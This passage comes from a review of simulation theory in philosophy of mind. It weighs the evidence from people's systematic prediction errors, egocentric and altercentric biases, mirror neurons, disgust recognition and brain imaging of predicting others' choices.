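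The garment example has held up less well. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kühberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) reports a series of experiments in which people preferred the rightmost item only in one particular spatial arrangement. Others could predict this preference correctly if they had enough information to imagine the situation. The paper concludes that this result, along with other successful predictions of choices, strengthens the case for simulation. It at least removes one of the failed predictions that the argument began with.

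Harris attributed the students' mistakes about the suicide notes to the way they heard the story. The real participants first came to believe in their talent and only later learned that the test was a sham. The students heard both facts together, which Harris thought made it hard for them to imagine believing the first without suspecting the second. Stich and Nichols tried telling students the two facts about an hour apart. Most still predicted wrongly, but Stich and Nichols tested only a handful of students and did not present this as a controlled study.

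### Errors that lean one way

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, extended the argument from little-known effects to the general pattern of people's mistakes about each other. She begins with an example from physics. Many people expect an inner tube to keep curving through the air after it leaves a spiral water slide. Someone who tested this with a scale model might misjudge where the tube lands, but their errors would scatter around the right answer. Errors that all go in one direction suggest that people are relying on a false theory, in this case that the slide gives the tube a curving motion. Saxe argues that people's errors about minds are also systematic.

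Saxe's clearest example comes from Ted Ruffman's 1996 study of four-year-olds. A child and an onlooker watch as a bead from a dish of red and green beads goes into a bag, hidden from view. Another dish holds only yellow beads. The child knows the bead is green, but the onlooker does not. When the experimenter asks what colour the onlooker thinks it is, children overwhelmingly say red. None of them says yellow, so they are not answering at random. A child who simulated the onlooker correctly would say that the onlooker doesn't know, and a child who failed to set aside their own knowledge would say green. Saxe concludes that the children are applying a false rule that someone who doesn't know the answer will get it wrong.

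Three-year-olds also have trouble understanding where knowledge comes from. In a study by Jean Burr and Barbara Hofer, they could look at and touch pairs of objects, such as a cup of warm water and a cup of cold, and then had to say what two puppets could find out, one that could only look and one that could only feel. The children did no better than chance, as if any contact with an object revealed everything about it.

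Both studies are about attributing knowledge and belief, not predicting decisions. If Saxe is right about the studies, children use a theory to work out what others know, but they could still use their own practical reasoning to predict what those people will decide.

Saxe's adult examples come closer to decisions. People generally expect others to be more reasonable than they are, and Saxe thinks this is why experiments such as Stanley Milgram's on obedience became famous. But people sometimes expect others to be more self-serving than they are. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married people how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and how their spouses would answer. People expected their spouses to claim more of the good events and fewer of the bad, but the spouses did not. Undergraduates who had never met the couples expected even more of this bias.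 Saxe holds that simulation theorists cannot just say that the inputs were wrong, since they have to explain why people's predictions are too generous in one case and too cynical in another.

### The defence that the inputs were wrong

Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, accept this challenge. They propose that the errors follow a pattern because predictors do not share the feelings that trigger the target's biases, and so leave those biases out. They call this bias mismatch.

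Milgram's experiment is the best case for simulation theorists. An experimenter ordered participants to give a learner what they believed were electric shocks, and 26 of the 40 went on to the strongest shock. Fourteen Yale psychology students read a detailed description and predicted that between 0 and 3% of people would go that far. The students were calm and had time to reflect, and nobody was giving them orders. The participants were under such strain that 14 laughed nervously and three had uncontrollable seizures. Students who watched in secret, knowing that the shocks were fake, were also astonished, but they too were under no pressure.

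Günter Bierbrauer's 1973 re-enactment of the experiment gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Observers saw one participant obey to the end, and in some conditions they played the participant themselves. They still greatly underestimated how many other people would obey. Short and Riggs could reply that someone playing a part feels less pressure than someone who believes the shocks are real. That is probably true, but it means that, on their defence, a wrong prediction may count against simulation only when the observer's situation matches the participant's very closely.

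Short and Riggs also draw on the suicide-note experiment. People who watched the whole session live through a one-way mirror went on believing in the participant's talent, or lack of it, after hearing that the results were false. This suggests that people in nearly the same position as the participant share the bias. But these observers were asked how good the participant was at the task, not what the participant would go on believing, so this is not a successful prediction.

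The results for married couples are harder to explain. Short and Riggs point out that husbands and wives claimed too much responsibility for both good and bad events, probably because people remember their own actions more easily than anyone else's. They say predictors failed to simulate this effect of memory. That would explain why predictors missed what the spouses did, but not why they expected selfishness instead. When Kruger and Gilovich asked the undergraduates for their reasons, 83% explained at least one answer by saying, in effect, that people want to look good. Short and Riggs rightly warn that a prediction may fit a principle the predictor never used, but these predictors stated the principle themselves, and it leads to the mistake they made.

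Short and Riggs attribute the children's mistake about the beads to the processing rather than the inputs, using a model that Riggs developed with Donald Peterson. To simulate the onlooker, the child suppresses the fact that the bead is green, which the onlooker doesn't know. That leaves the fact that the bead came from the dish of red and green beads, so the onlooker might think it is either color. But the child is still suppressing "green" when answering, and so says "red". The error should disappear as children gain better control over what they suppress.

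This explains the answers as well as Saxe's rule does. An experimenter could try to separate the two explanations by asking whether the onlooker will guess the colour correctly, a question a child can answer without naming a colour. A child who follows the rule should say no, while a child who only has trouble saying "green" would have no particular reason to.

### Whether the defence makes simulation untestable

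Stich and Nichols noted in 1995 that pretend inputs always differ from real ones in some way, so a defender of simulation theory can blame any wrong prediction on the difference. They therefore asked simulation theorists to say in advance which features of the target's situation the inputs must match. They also argued that if small differences in the inputs are enough to ruin a prediction, people should not succeed as often as they do.

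Short and Riggs's defence has a testable consequence. If predictors go wrong because they are calm, they should do better when their feelings are closer to the target's, and an experimenter could vary the feelings while keeping the information the same. But Short and Riggs weaken this test by adding that, where there is little emotion, predictors go wrong because they reason slowly about a decision the target made quickly. They also allow that people sometimes take account of bias, as when they imagine how a pompous colleague will react to a success. On their account, someone who knows about this kind of self-deception can predict that the colleague will be too pleased with himself. That is hard to tell apart from applying a generalisation about vain people.

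The research on garments suggests a fairer test. Experimenters can give some predictors a thin description and others a vivid one, and see whether the second group correctly predicts an effect that neither group has heard of. The result would test simulation theory only if the experimenters decided beforehand what counts as adequate input. If they call the input adequate because the predictions were right, no result could count against the theory.

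Heal can respond differently, because she limits simulation to rational connections between thoughts. Owning a mug does not make it a better mug, so on her view we should not expect simulation to capture the endowment effect. Stich and Nichols reply that Mr Tees's extra distress is no more rational than the endowment effect, yet people predict it with confidence. They also cite the Linda problem, in which most people judge that Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In informal trials, Stich and Nichols found that observers predicted this mistake well. Rationality therefore does not reliably separate the errors that people foresee from those they don't.

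Stich and Nichols would drop the appeal to rationality and keep only the idea that some mental systems do not work on pretend inputs. Systematic errors would then be clues to what people cannot simulate. This is a reasonable way to do research, but the errors would no longer test whether people simulate at all.

Theory-theorists have similar freedom to explain wrong predictions, since they allow that folk psychology may be false or incomplete. For example, Saxe inferred from children's answers that they follow the rule that ignorance means getting it wrong, so those answers cannot also confirm that they follow it.

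Saxe reports that Nichols and Stich had partly changed their minds by 2003. They noticed that people often mispredict biased decisions and perceptual illusions but seldom mispredict what others will infer. They concluded that there is a strong initial presumption that accurate mindreading relies on simulation and inaccurate mindreading on something else. Saxe disagrees, because naive theories last only if their short cuts usually work, so a theory would also be right most of the time. Her argument is stronger, since the original argument already assumed that a good tacit theory would produce correct predictions. The difference between inferences and decisions still needs explaining, and it suggests that people may simulate others' inferences but not their decisions.

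Saxe allows that a mixed account, in which a naive theory of psychology helps to choose the inputs to a simulation, could explain all the errors, but it would lose the simplicity that made simulation attractive. She also concedes that simulation theory can explain one kind of error. People tend to assume that others know what they themselves know, as we would expect if they start from their own beliefs and adjust them too little.

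## Egocentric errors: attributing one's own states to others

People often make egocentric errors, attributing what they know, want or feel to someone who does not share it. Saxe allowed that simulation theory can explain some of these errors, and Goldman argued in 2006 that no rival theory can.

De Vignemont and Mercier (2013), in *Under influence*, trace these errors to the first step of a simulation, in which the predictor chooses the inputs. A predictor who fails to keep their own belief about Station Road out of the simulation will expect Ana at the wrong stop. Simulation theory therefore predicts that errors will be biased towards the predictor's own state of mind.

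The predictor's own belief played no role in the theory-theorist's derivation. Theory-theorists can give it one by adding a rule that other people believe what I believe unless I have reason to think otherwise. Goldman finds such a rule plausible for young children but not for adults, who make egocentric errors even in simple situations. In a 2003 study by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, adults hid an object in a bag without the experimenter's knowledge. The experimenter then asked them to move various objects around a grid. When a description fitted the hidden object better than anything in the grid, participants frequently took the bag, although the experimenter could not have meant it.

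De Vignemont and Mercier doubt that these participants were mindreading. The participants may just have looked for the object that best matched the description, without considering what the experimenter had in mind. If so, their mistake is not evidence of how people read minds when they try.

Wallin (2011), in *Is egocentric bias evidence for simulation theory?*, gives theory-theorists a better reply. A person's own beliefs are good evidence of what others believe, so attributing them to others is a sensible short cut, even though it leads to egocentric errors. Wallin argues that this explanation is as simple as Goldman's. It at least shows that the existence of egocentric errors cannot by itself decide between the accounts.

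The details of egocentric errors might help decide between theory-theory and simulation theory. *Children Are Cursed*, a study of three- to five-year-olds, found that children misjudged what another person knew only when they knew more than that person. This is hard to explain with a rule that other minds are like one's own, because an ignorant child who followed it would assume that everyone else was ignorant too. Simulation theorists can say that an ignorant child has no knowledge to project onto others. But theory-theorists can explain the results equally well with a narrower rule, that others know what I know.

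### The curse of knowledge

The phrase "curse of knowledge" comes from research on business forecasts. In 1989, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported that well-informed people could not fully ignore what they knew when they predicted what less-informed people would forecast. In 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom looked for the same bias in adults' reasoning about false beliefs.

They adapted the story of Maxi. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Those who knew only that the violin was in "another container" gave the red one 23% on average and the blue one 71%. Those who knew that it was in the red container gave the red one 34% and the blue one 59%.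 Those who knew that it was in the purple container, which stood somewhere else, gave the red one 19%.

Vicki doesn't know about the move in any version, so what participants know should not affect their predictions. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' own knowledge does affect their predictions when there is a plausible reason for the other person to act in line with it. Here, Vicki might go to the red container because it stands where the original container was.

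Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times with larger groups. They measured the effect by *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The effect was 0.47 in Birch and Bloom's data and 0.20 across the seven new experiments combined. With about 50 people in each group, the original study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.20. In the largest repeat, people who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container 22%, and those who did not know gave it 17%.

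One of the seven experiments also raises a doubt about what the ratings measure. In an extra condition, Denise rearranged the containers, but the story did not mention her touching the violin. Participants gave the red container 29%, not significantly less than the 33% from people who knew that the violin was inside it. Some participants may have thought that Vicki would go back to the same spot in the room.

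Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found somewhat larger effects in three experiments with 283, 281 and 744 people (*d* = 0.31 across the three). In the last, participants who knew where a ball was gave that container a 40% probability on average, against 29% from those who did not know. Participants made predictions about a person from their own ethnic group, a person from another, or a dog. Farrar and Ostojić expected less bias towards more distant targets, but in the largest experiment the bias was about the same for all three. In the first experiment, people may have assumed that the dog could smell the ball, so in the other two they placed the containers behind windows and asked which window the dog would scratch.

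Samuel (2023), in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?*, found a different pattern in the same kind of task. Participants who knew only that a ball had moved gave higher ratings to boxes the story never mentioned than did participants who knew where the ball was. Samuel suggests that egocentric errors may be more likely when people are unsure and deliberate more. If so, comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of knowledge, because the less informed group has its own bias.

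O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023), in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias*, tried to measure directly how strongly people's own knowledge draws them towards an answer. Participants watched videos in which a woman had either a true or a false belief about where some keys were. They then answered questions about where the keys were or where the woman thought they were, by moving a computer mouse to one of two answers in the top corners of the screen. If the wrong answer attracts someone, the path of the mouse bends towards it.

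The design has four combinations of question and video, and an egocentric bias should appear only when the question is about the woman's belief and that belief is false. In the other three, the participant's own knowledge gives the right answer. So a false belief should make the mouse path bend more on questions about her belief than on questions about the keys. O'Connor and colleagues found no sign of this in three experiments. In the first two, a false belief made answers slower and paths less direct for both questions. Questions about belief were also harder in general, even when the woman's belief was true. Many earlier studies had taken slow answers about false beliefs as evidence of egocentric bias without comparing them with both answers about true beliefs and answers about reality.

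O'Connor and colleagues also re-examined a result from the sandbox task, in which people point to where someone will search along a continuous stretch of sand. Adults' answers tend to be biased slightly towards the object's true location. But some answers in one data set were far from the right place, perhaps because people had forgotten part of the story. Without participants who missed by 14 inches or more, the bias was less than half an inch and not statistically significant.

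Adults therefore seem to have at most a small bias when they report someone's simple false belief or predict what that person will do. This is compatible with simulation theory, which doesn't imply that quarantine fails at any particular rate. But it weakens Goldman's case, which relied on adults making such errors even in easy situations.

The curse of knowledge may matter more for children. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that younger children are as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief task that does not require them to overcome it. This finding supports Gordon's explanation of three-year-olds' errors, but it fits equally well with the nativist proposal that three-year-olds cannot inhibit a default answer.

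Some of these errors also occur in tasks that don't involve another person's mind. Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*, cite a study in which adults indicated where an object would appear in a film that showed its location wrongly. Their answers leaned towards the true location about as much as when they predicted where a person with a false belief would look. A film has no beliefs to simulate. Simulation theorists can answer that both tasks require people to reason from something they know to be false, and that this is the difficult part of simulation. But then the errors show only that people find this kind of reasoning hard, whether or not they are simulating someone.

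### Prices, thirst and touch

People may find it harder to set aside their own wants and feelings than their own knowledge when they think about other people. *It's Not You, It's Me*, a review of research on perspective-taking, lists thirst, discomfort and valuations of objects among the things people project onto others.

In a 2000 study of the endowment effect, Leaf Van Boven, David Dunning and George Loewenstein reported that owners overestimated what buyers would pay, and buyers underestimated what owners would accept. Both assumed that the other side's valuation was closer to their own than it was, and this cost them money in a market. They made this mistake partly because they could not predict how much they would value the object in the other role.

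The errors lean towards the predictor's own position, as simulation theory predicts. But they raise the same difficulty as the students' mistakes about mugs, and they also suggest that owners cannot pretend to lack an attachment they already have.

Van Boven and Loewenstein's later study of thirst is better evidence for simulation theory. They asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water, and to say whether hunger or thirst would bother the hikers more. People who had just exercised were more likely to say thirst than people who were about to exercise. The two groups presumably had the same general knowledge about hikers, hunger and thirst, and differed mainly in how their bodies felt. If people's predictions change with their own bodily states, they are probably using their own responses to make those predictions. A theory-theorist could reply that thirst makes people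 think of facts about thirst, which they then apply. That is possible, but it requires the extra claim that a bodily state changes which parts of the theory people consult.

Emotions can have a similar influence. *Affective states influence emotion perception* describes experiments in which the participant and another person are touched at the same time, each by something pleasant or unpleasant. When the two experiences differ, participants' judgements of the other person's feelings tend to shift towards their own feelings. A simple rule that others feel the same as oneself does not explain this well, since participants know that the other person is being touched by something different.

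### Starting from oneself and adjusting

Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people begin with their own perspective and adjust it step by step until they reach an answer that seems plausible for the other person, which usually means they stop too soon. As this account predicts, the researchers found that errors grew when people were in a hurry and shrank when they had a reason to be accurate. People also took longer to say that someone else would see a thing differently than to say that the other person would see it the same way.

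Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell tested the idea by timing people's judgements of others' preferences and attitudes. Participants took longer the further their answer for the other person was from their own, as we would expect if they started from their own answer and adjusted it. This held only when the other person seemed similar to them. Tamir and Mitchell suggest that people may not use their own views at all when judging those who seem very different. Farrar and Ostojić's results with the dog fit this badly, but their task was about a belief, not a preference.

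Anchoring and adjustment resembles Gordon's version of simulation, in which people keep their own beliefs by default and change them as needed, but the changes come at different points. In Gordon's account, the predictor changes a belief about where the bus leaves from and then decides as Ana would. In Epley and colleagues' account, a predictor could start from their own finished answer, such as how funny they find a joke, and revise it directly without running any process off-line. The predictor must also know which way to adjust and roughly how far, which probably requires information about how people differ. Evidence of anchoring therefore supports the idea that people use themselves as a starting point, but it does not show that they run their own decision-making on someone else's inputs.

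### Whether trying to take someone's perspective helps

If people make egocentric errors because they simulate carelessly, they might do better when they try harder to imagine the other person's position. In 25 experiments reported in 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Epley asked participants to read emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, detect lies, or predict their spouses' preferences. They told some participants to take the other person's perspective. Most people expected this instruction to help, but it did not consistently improve accuracy and, if anything, slightly reduced it overall. In the last experiment, people became more accurate when they could ask the other person.

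The instruction did reduce egocentric bias, as people relied less on their own reactions, but what they relied on instead was no better. Samuel and colleagues (2020) found a similar reduction when participants judged the colour of a disc seen through a blue filter. When participants could not see the filtered disc themselves, their answers leaned towards its true colour, but this bias disappeared when they were told to imagine how the disc looked to another person.

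These results do not refute simulation theory. Participants who were not given the instruction may have been simulating already, and imagining a spouse's point of view adds no new information about what the spouse likes. The results do count against the idea that simulation makes people accurate simply because human minds are alike. Simulation also requires accurate information about the other person, which people often have to get by asking.

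The results also show that an egocentric answer can be correct. People who live in the same place and have similar tastes often agree, so someone who drops their own answer may be giving up a correct one.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Social psychologists have often found that people's predictions about others correlate with their own answers, and many have taken this as evidence that people project themselves onto others. In 2012, Claudia Bazinger and Anton Kühberger objected that someone who relied entirely on theoretical knowledge would produce the same correlation.

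Suppose a predictor and a friend would give the same answers to eight out of ten questions about food and films. The predictor has learned the friend's tastes and predicts all ten answers correctly. Eight of the predictions will match the predictor's own answers, even though the predictor never consulted them. To find evidence of projection, an experimenter has to check whether the predictor attributes their own answers to the friend on the two questions where they disagree.

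Psychologists can avoid this problem by comparing people who answer the same question differently. Suppose that people who would take a taxi home estimate that taxis are popular, while people who would take the bus estimate that they are not. Nobody's theory can be accurate in both groups, because the true proportion is the same for both. Even so, the difference need not come from simulation or from any mistake in reasoning. Someone's own choice is a small piece of evidence about what people choose. If a person has no idea how many people would take a taxi, and considers every proportion from 0 to 100% equally likely, the standard formula for updating the estimate is

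(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of people observed and *k* is the number of them who would take a taxi. Someone who has observed only themselves should estimate two-thirds if they would take one and one-third if they would not. This is the sense in which Wallin thinks that people's own beliefs are informative about others'.

The psychologist Joachim Krueger defended social psychologists' neglect of theory by arguing that people readily generalise from themselves to others. Bazinger and Kühberger (2012) replied to him in *Theory use in social predictions*. Krueger's evidence does show that people use themselves as a guide. But "most people are like me" is a generalisation about people, and someone who applies it to their own preference is reasoning from a premise about psychology. An experimenter needs evidence of how people arrived at their answer to show that they simulated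 the other person.

### When another person's belief affects one's own judgement

Another person's false belief can also affect the actions of someone who knows it is false. De Vignemont and Mercier call this an altercentric error. They describe a 2010 experiment by Ágnes Kovács and colleagues in which participants watched a video of a smurf, a ball and a screen, and pressed a button as soon as they saw the ball. Participants were quicker when they expected the ball to be behind the screen, and just as quick when only the smurf expected it there.

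In other experiments from the same year, by Dana Samson and colleagues, participants said how many discs they could see on the walls of a room containing a computer-drawn figure. They answered more slowly when the figure could see fewer discs than they could. They also made more mistakes, but only in the two experiments that required them to switch between their own perspective and the figure's. When they never had to take the figure's perspective, the delay was small.

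De Vignemont and Mercier argue that simulation makes altercentric errors likely, although such errors at first seem to be a problem for Goldman, who thinks that people know their own minds first and understand others through themselves. When a predictor simulates the smurf, the belief that the ball is behind the screen is a pretend belief in the predictor's own mind, with a kind of label marking it as the smurf's. The label may get lost, so that the predictor treats the belief as their own, or it may stay in place while the system that controls action uses the wrong belief. De Vignemont and Mercier compare the first mistake to emotional contagion, in which someone catches another person's anxiety without realising where it came from.

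Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, tested this prediction in a real sandbox. A participant and another person watched an experimenter bury a ball in a trough about a metre long. The other person left, and the participant watched the experimenter move the ball up to half a metre. When the other person came back, the participant marked where the ball was. On comparison trials, the other person also saw the move before leaving.

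If people represent another person's belief without adopting it, that belief should not affect their own search. If they simulate it, their marks might shift towards the place where the other person thinks the ball is. The first two experiments, with 34 participants each, both found such a shift, of about one centimetre. In the first experiment, the shift appeared after participants named the colour of the other person's glove, but not after they said which hand it was on. Samuel and colleagues had expected the reverse, because the question about the hand required participants to imagine the other person's physical position.

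In the third experiment, Samuel and colleagues hid the ball's new location from the 64 participants, so that participants' own knowledge could not mask any effect of the other person's belief. Participants knew only that the ball had moved, and had to guess where. Their marks were on average 31.4 centimetres from the original place when the other person falsely believed the ball was still there, and 28.3 centimetres when the other person also knew that it had moved. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from the one simulation theory predicts. Samuel and colleagues concluded that adults probably do not simulate others' beliefs automatically, or that such simulations do not affect their own actions.

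The third experiment was larger, but it also changed the task. In the first two, participants had a belief about where the ball was, and a simulated belief could have interfered with it. In the third they were guessing, perhaps by a process that does not use beliefs about location, as Samuel and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is good evidence that the one-centimetre effect is not robust, but weaker evidence that people do not simulate.

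Even a reliable shift would not have distinguished simulation from the use of a theory. Someone who understands another person's belief through a theory may predict that the other person will search in the old place, and this predicted movement could interfere with their own. Samuel and colleagues included an account of this kind among the three they compared. They also cite an earlier study by Robert Lurz and colleagues in which chimpanzees searched for food closer to where another individual wrongly believed it was. They suggest that simulation may be an older ability that adult humans no longer use by default for beliefs, though they describe this as speculation.

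De Vignemont and Mercier raise an evolutionary objection to simulation theory. If people often fail to keep their own beliefs out of a simulation, they should also often fail to keep pretend beliefs out of their own decisions. They would then act on other people's mistakes, and natural selection should have worked against a method of mindreading that caused this. The later experiments with adults weaken this objection, because both effects now look small. But simulation theorists can't use this reply and still cite frequent egocentric errors about beliefs as evidence for their theory. Their best evidence from egocentric errors comes from thirst and touch, where the predictor's own feelings change the prediction.

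## Evidence from the brain

Brain research offers stronger evidence that people reuse their own mental systems to produce states like other people's than that they rely on these states to read minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, picturing something activates some of the brain areas used for seeing. Some patients who do not notice the left half of what is in front of them also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. These findings are good evidence of reuse, but picturing something is not in itself mindreading.

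### Mirror neurons

At the end of the 1980s, Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues in Parma were recording single neurons in a part of the monkey brain that prepares movements. Many of these neurons responded to the goal of an action. Some, for example, fired whenever the monkey grasped an object, whichever hand it used. Some of the same neurons also fired when a monkey watched an experimenter grasp something while setting up the next trial. The researchers called them mirror neurons.

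Humans seem to have something similar. Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated people's motor cortex with magnetic pulses. Watching someone else's hand action made the observers' own muscles for that action more responsive.

In 1998, Goldman and Vittorio Gallese, one of the discoverers of mirror neurons, connected these neurons with simulation theory. When a monkey grasps food, the activity of its mirror neurons amounts to a plan to grasp it. When the monkey watches someone else grasp food, it forms the same plan but does not carry it out. Simulation theorists think people explain an action by finding a goal that would have led them to do the same thing, and Gallese and Goldman compared the monkey's response to this process. They suggested only that mirror neurons are a primitive form of simulation,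 or an evolutionary precursor of it. But they thought the discovery favoured simulation theory, because theory-theory gives no reason to expect an observer's brain to match the brain of the person observed.

Jacob doubts that matching a movement could reveal the intention behind it. Suppose Ana raises her arm at the kerb. An observer who mirrors the movement has a plan to raise an arm, but Ana could be hailing a taxi or waving to a friend. Even an observer who somehow mirrored the goal of stopping a taxi would not learn that she believes she has missed the last bus. Mirroring reveals at most the goal of a movement, while predicting a decision starts from the person's beliefs and desires.

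Jacob also thinks that Gallese and Goldman had the order of events reversed. On his view, which draws on Csibra's *Mirror neurons and action observation*, the observer first works out what the other person intends, and the mirror neurons then compute a movement that would achieve it. This fits well with the finding that some mirror neurons fire when a hand reaches behind a screen if the monkey knows an object is there, but not if it knows that nothing is there. The monkey's knowledge of the situation must therefore affect the mirroring, so mirroring doesn't depend on the sight of the movement alone, though this doesn't prove that the monkey has already identified the intention.

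Evidence from patients also suggests that people can understand actions without being able to produce them. Some people with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, cannot use tools correctly but still recognise what others are doing with them, while other patients show the reverse pattern. If people recognised an action by running their own system for producing it, damage to that system should impair recognition too.

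Goldman accepts that mirroring is not enough for mindreading, because an observer must also classify the mirrored state and attribute it to the other person. He now calls mirroring "low-level" simulation and distinguishes it from "high-level" simulation, which uses imagination. Mirroring is automatic and depends on perceiving the other person, whereas a predictor can deliberately simulate Ana's decision while she is miles away. Mirror neurons therefore provide little evidence about how people predict decisions, even if Gallese and Goldman were right about what the neurons do.

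### Feeling disgust and recognising it

The evidence is stronger for emotions. In 2003, Bruno Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Participants watched clips of people with disgusted faces and later inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula, part of a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, responded to both.

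Gallese and colleagues think that to have such a mirrored feeling is already to understand the other person's emotion. The usual objection is that someone can feel a twinge of disgust on seeing John's face without judging that John is disgusted. Wicker and colleagues did not ask their participants to identify anyone's emotion, so their experiment cannot show whether the shared brain activity helps people identify emotions.

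If feeling disgust helps people recognise it in others, people who lose the feeling should also lose the ability to recognise it. Goldman cited two patients, NK and B, who had extensive damage to the insula and had trouble recognising disgust in faces. Barlassina (2012), in *Simulation is not enough*, agrees with Goldman about faces but finds this evidence weak. The researchers who studied B inferred the loss of feeling from everyday contact and did not test for it. NK filled in a questionnaire, which probably measures what people know about disgust better than what they feel.

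Barlassina relies instead on Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that gradually damages the brain. In a 2005 study, people with the disease reacted abnormally to smells such as vomit and tastes such as ketchup mixed with yogurt. Their general sense of smell was no worse than the comparison group's, and they rated pleasant smells and tastes normally. Other studies found that people with the disease have great difficulty recognising disgust in faces, as do people who carry the gene but have no symptoms yet. These carriers had more difficulty the more their insula had shrunk.

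This paired loss is better evidence for simulation than shared activity is, because it suggests that recognising disgust depends on being able to feel it. It is not conclusive, since Huntington's disease also affects movement and thinking. A theory-theorist could also say that the brain stores information about disgusted faces near the system that produces the feeling, so damage there would impair both recognition and feeling.

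Hillel Aviezer and colleagues later found a case in which one of the two abilities was impaired but the other was not. They asked 21 people in the early stages of the disease to choose which of six words, such as "anger" or "disgust", best described the emotion in a photograph. The participants did badly with disgusted faces. But they did about as well as the comparison group when the researchers showed them a picture of a man holding dirty underwear, with his face removed from the picture.

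Barlassina argues that the participants could not have answered by simulation. If they cannot feel disgust, they cannot mirror it, and they probably cannot imagine it in Goldman's sense, which requires recreating the feeling. Copying the man's posture would not help either, because no posture is unique to disgust. If he held a pencil the same way, he would just seem to be holding it carefully. Barlassina concludes that the participants used their knowledge that dirty underwear disgusts people. People with the disease do seem to keep such knowledge. In another study, all the participants with the disease classed a picture of a cockroach on leftover pizza as disgusting.

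Barlassina's mixed account holds that people recognise disgust in a face by simulation and infer it from the surroundings by theory. This division is plausible, but the argument for it is open to two objections. First, the tests show that people with Huntington's disease react abnormally to disgusting things, but these people may still feel some disgust, which might be enough for simulation to work in an obvious case. Second, participants might have picked the word "disgust" because they associate it with dirty underwear, without considering how the man felt, in which case they were using what they knew but not reading his mind.

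### Learning and predicting another person's choices

People can recognize disgust in a face without practical reasoning. Studies in which participants predict another person's choices or choose on their behalf are closer to the case of Ana, and two of the most useful appeared in 2012.

In the first, Shinsuke Suzuki, Hiroyuki Nakahara and colleagues used a standard model of how people learn from rewards. Someone expects an option to be worth *V* and then receives a reward *r*. The difference, *r* − *V*, is the reward prediction error, and the person updates the expected value by adding a fraction α of this error:

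new *V* = *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

If someone expects 0.5, receives 1, and has a learning rate α of 0.2, their new expectation is 0.6. Participants learned in this way in one task, where they made choices for themselves. In another, they watched someone else's choices and rewards and predicted what that person would choose next. The researchers could then apply the same formula to the other person's rewards and look for brain activity that varied with the result. RIKEN, the Japanese institute where they worked, explains that a person's own brain signals are normally hard to separate from those of the mind they are simulating.

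Suzuki and colleagues found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, followed the reward prediction errors in both tasks. According to *Minimalist Social-Affective Value for Use in Joint Action*, the same region also carried signals for the participants' decisions in both. Upper parts of the prefrontal cortex carried another signal, for the difference between what the other person did and what the participant had expected. An abstract for Caltech's *Behavioral Social Neuroscience Seminar* interprets the reward signal as people directly using their own learning process to model someone else's, and the action signal as a way of tracking how the other person varies. If that is right, people start by simulating and then correct the result by watching what the other person does.

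Later work partly supports the idea of a shared reward signal. Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, report a meta-analysis in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed reward prediction errors whether the reward went to the participant or to someone else. Findings are mixed for the striatum, a deeper structure central to learning from one's own rewards. Some experiments found that it also follows errors about other people's rewards, but the meta-analysis did not. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* describes an experiment that found separate signals, with the striatum following participants' own prediction errors and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex following errors about another person's outcomes.

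Many such studies examine how people learn from others, not how they predict them. A diner who sees someone enjoying the soup can conclude that the soup is good without considering what that person had expected. A brain signal that correlates with other people's rewards may therefore reflect what the observer is learning about the options. Suzuki and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence about mindreading because participants had to predict the other person's choices.

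Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, studied choices between a small sum of money soon and a larger sum later. People differ in how much they discount a delayed reward. One common formula makes a sum *A* after *D* days worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) today to someone whose discount rate is *k*. Given a choice between $10 now and $30 in 30 days, someone with a *k* of 0.01 values the later sum at about $23 and prefers it by $13. Someone with a *k* of 0.1 values it at only $7.50 and prefers the $10 by $2.50. The $13 and $2.50 are their value differences, meaning the value each person puts on the option they would choose minus the value they put on the other. The two people's value differences vary differently from one choice to the next, so researchers can look for each in brain activity.

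Nicolle and colleagues screened 87 people and formed ten pairs, each with one patient and one impatient member. Each participant learned their partner's preferences by trial and error from the partner's earlier choices. In the scanner, participants then made new choices, for themselves in some blocks and as their partner would have in others. At the end, one of the choices they made for their partner determined what the partner received.

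When participants chose for themselves, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the difference in how much they valued the options. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a neighbouring region higher up, tracked the same difference for their partner, although the partner's preferences were irrelevant to the choice. When participants chose for their partner, the ventromedial region tracked the partner's values and the dorsomedial region tracked the participant's own. Along the line between the regions, there was a strong gradient from choices that participants carried out to choices that they only modelled (*p* < 0.00001), but no significant gradient from self to other (*p* > 0.30).

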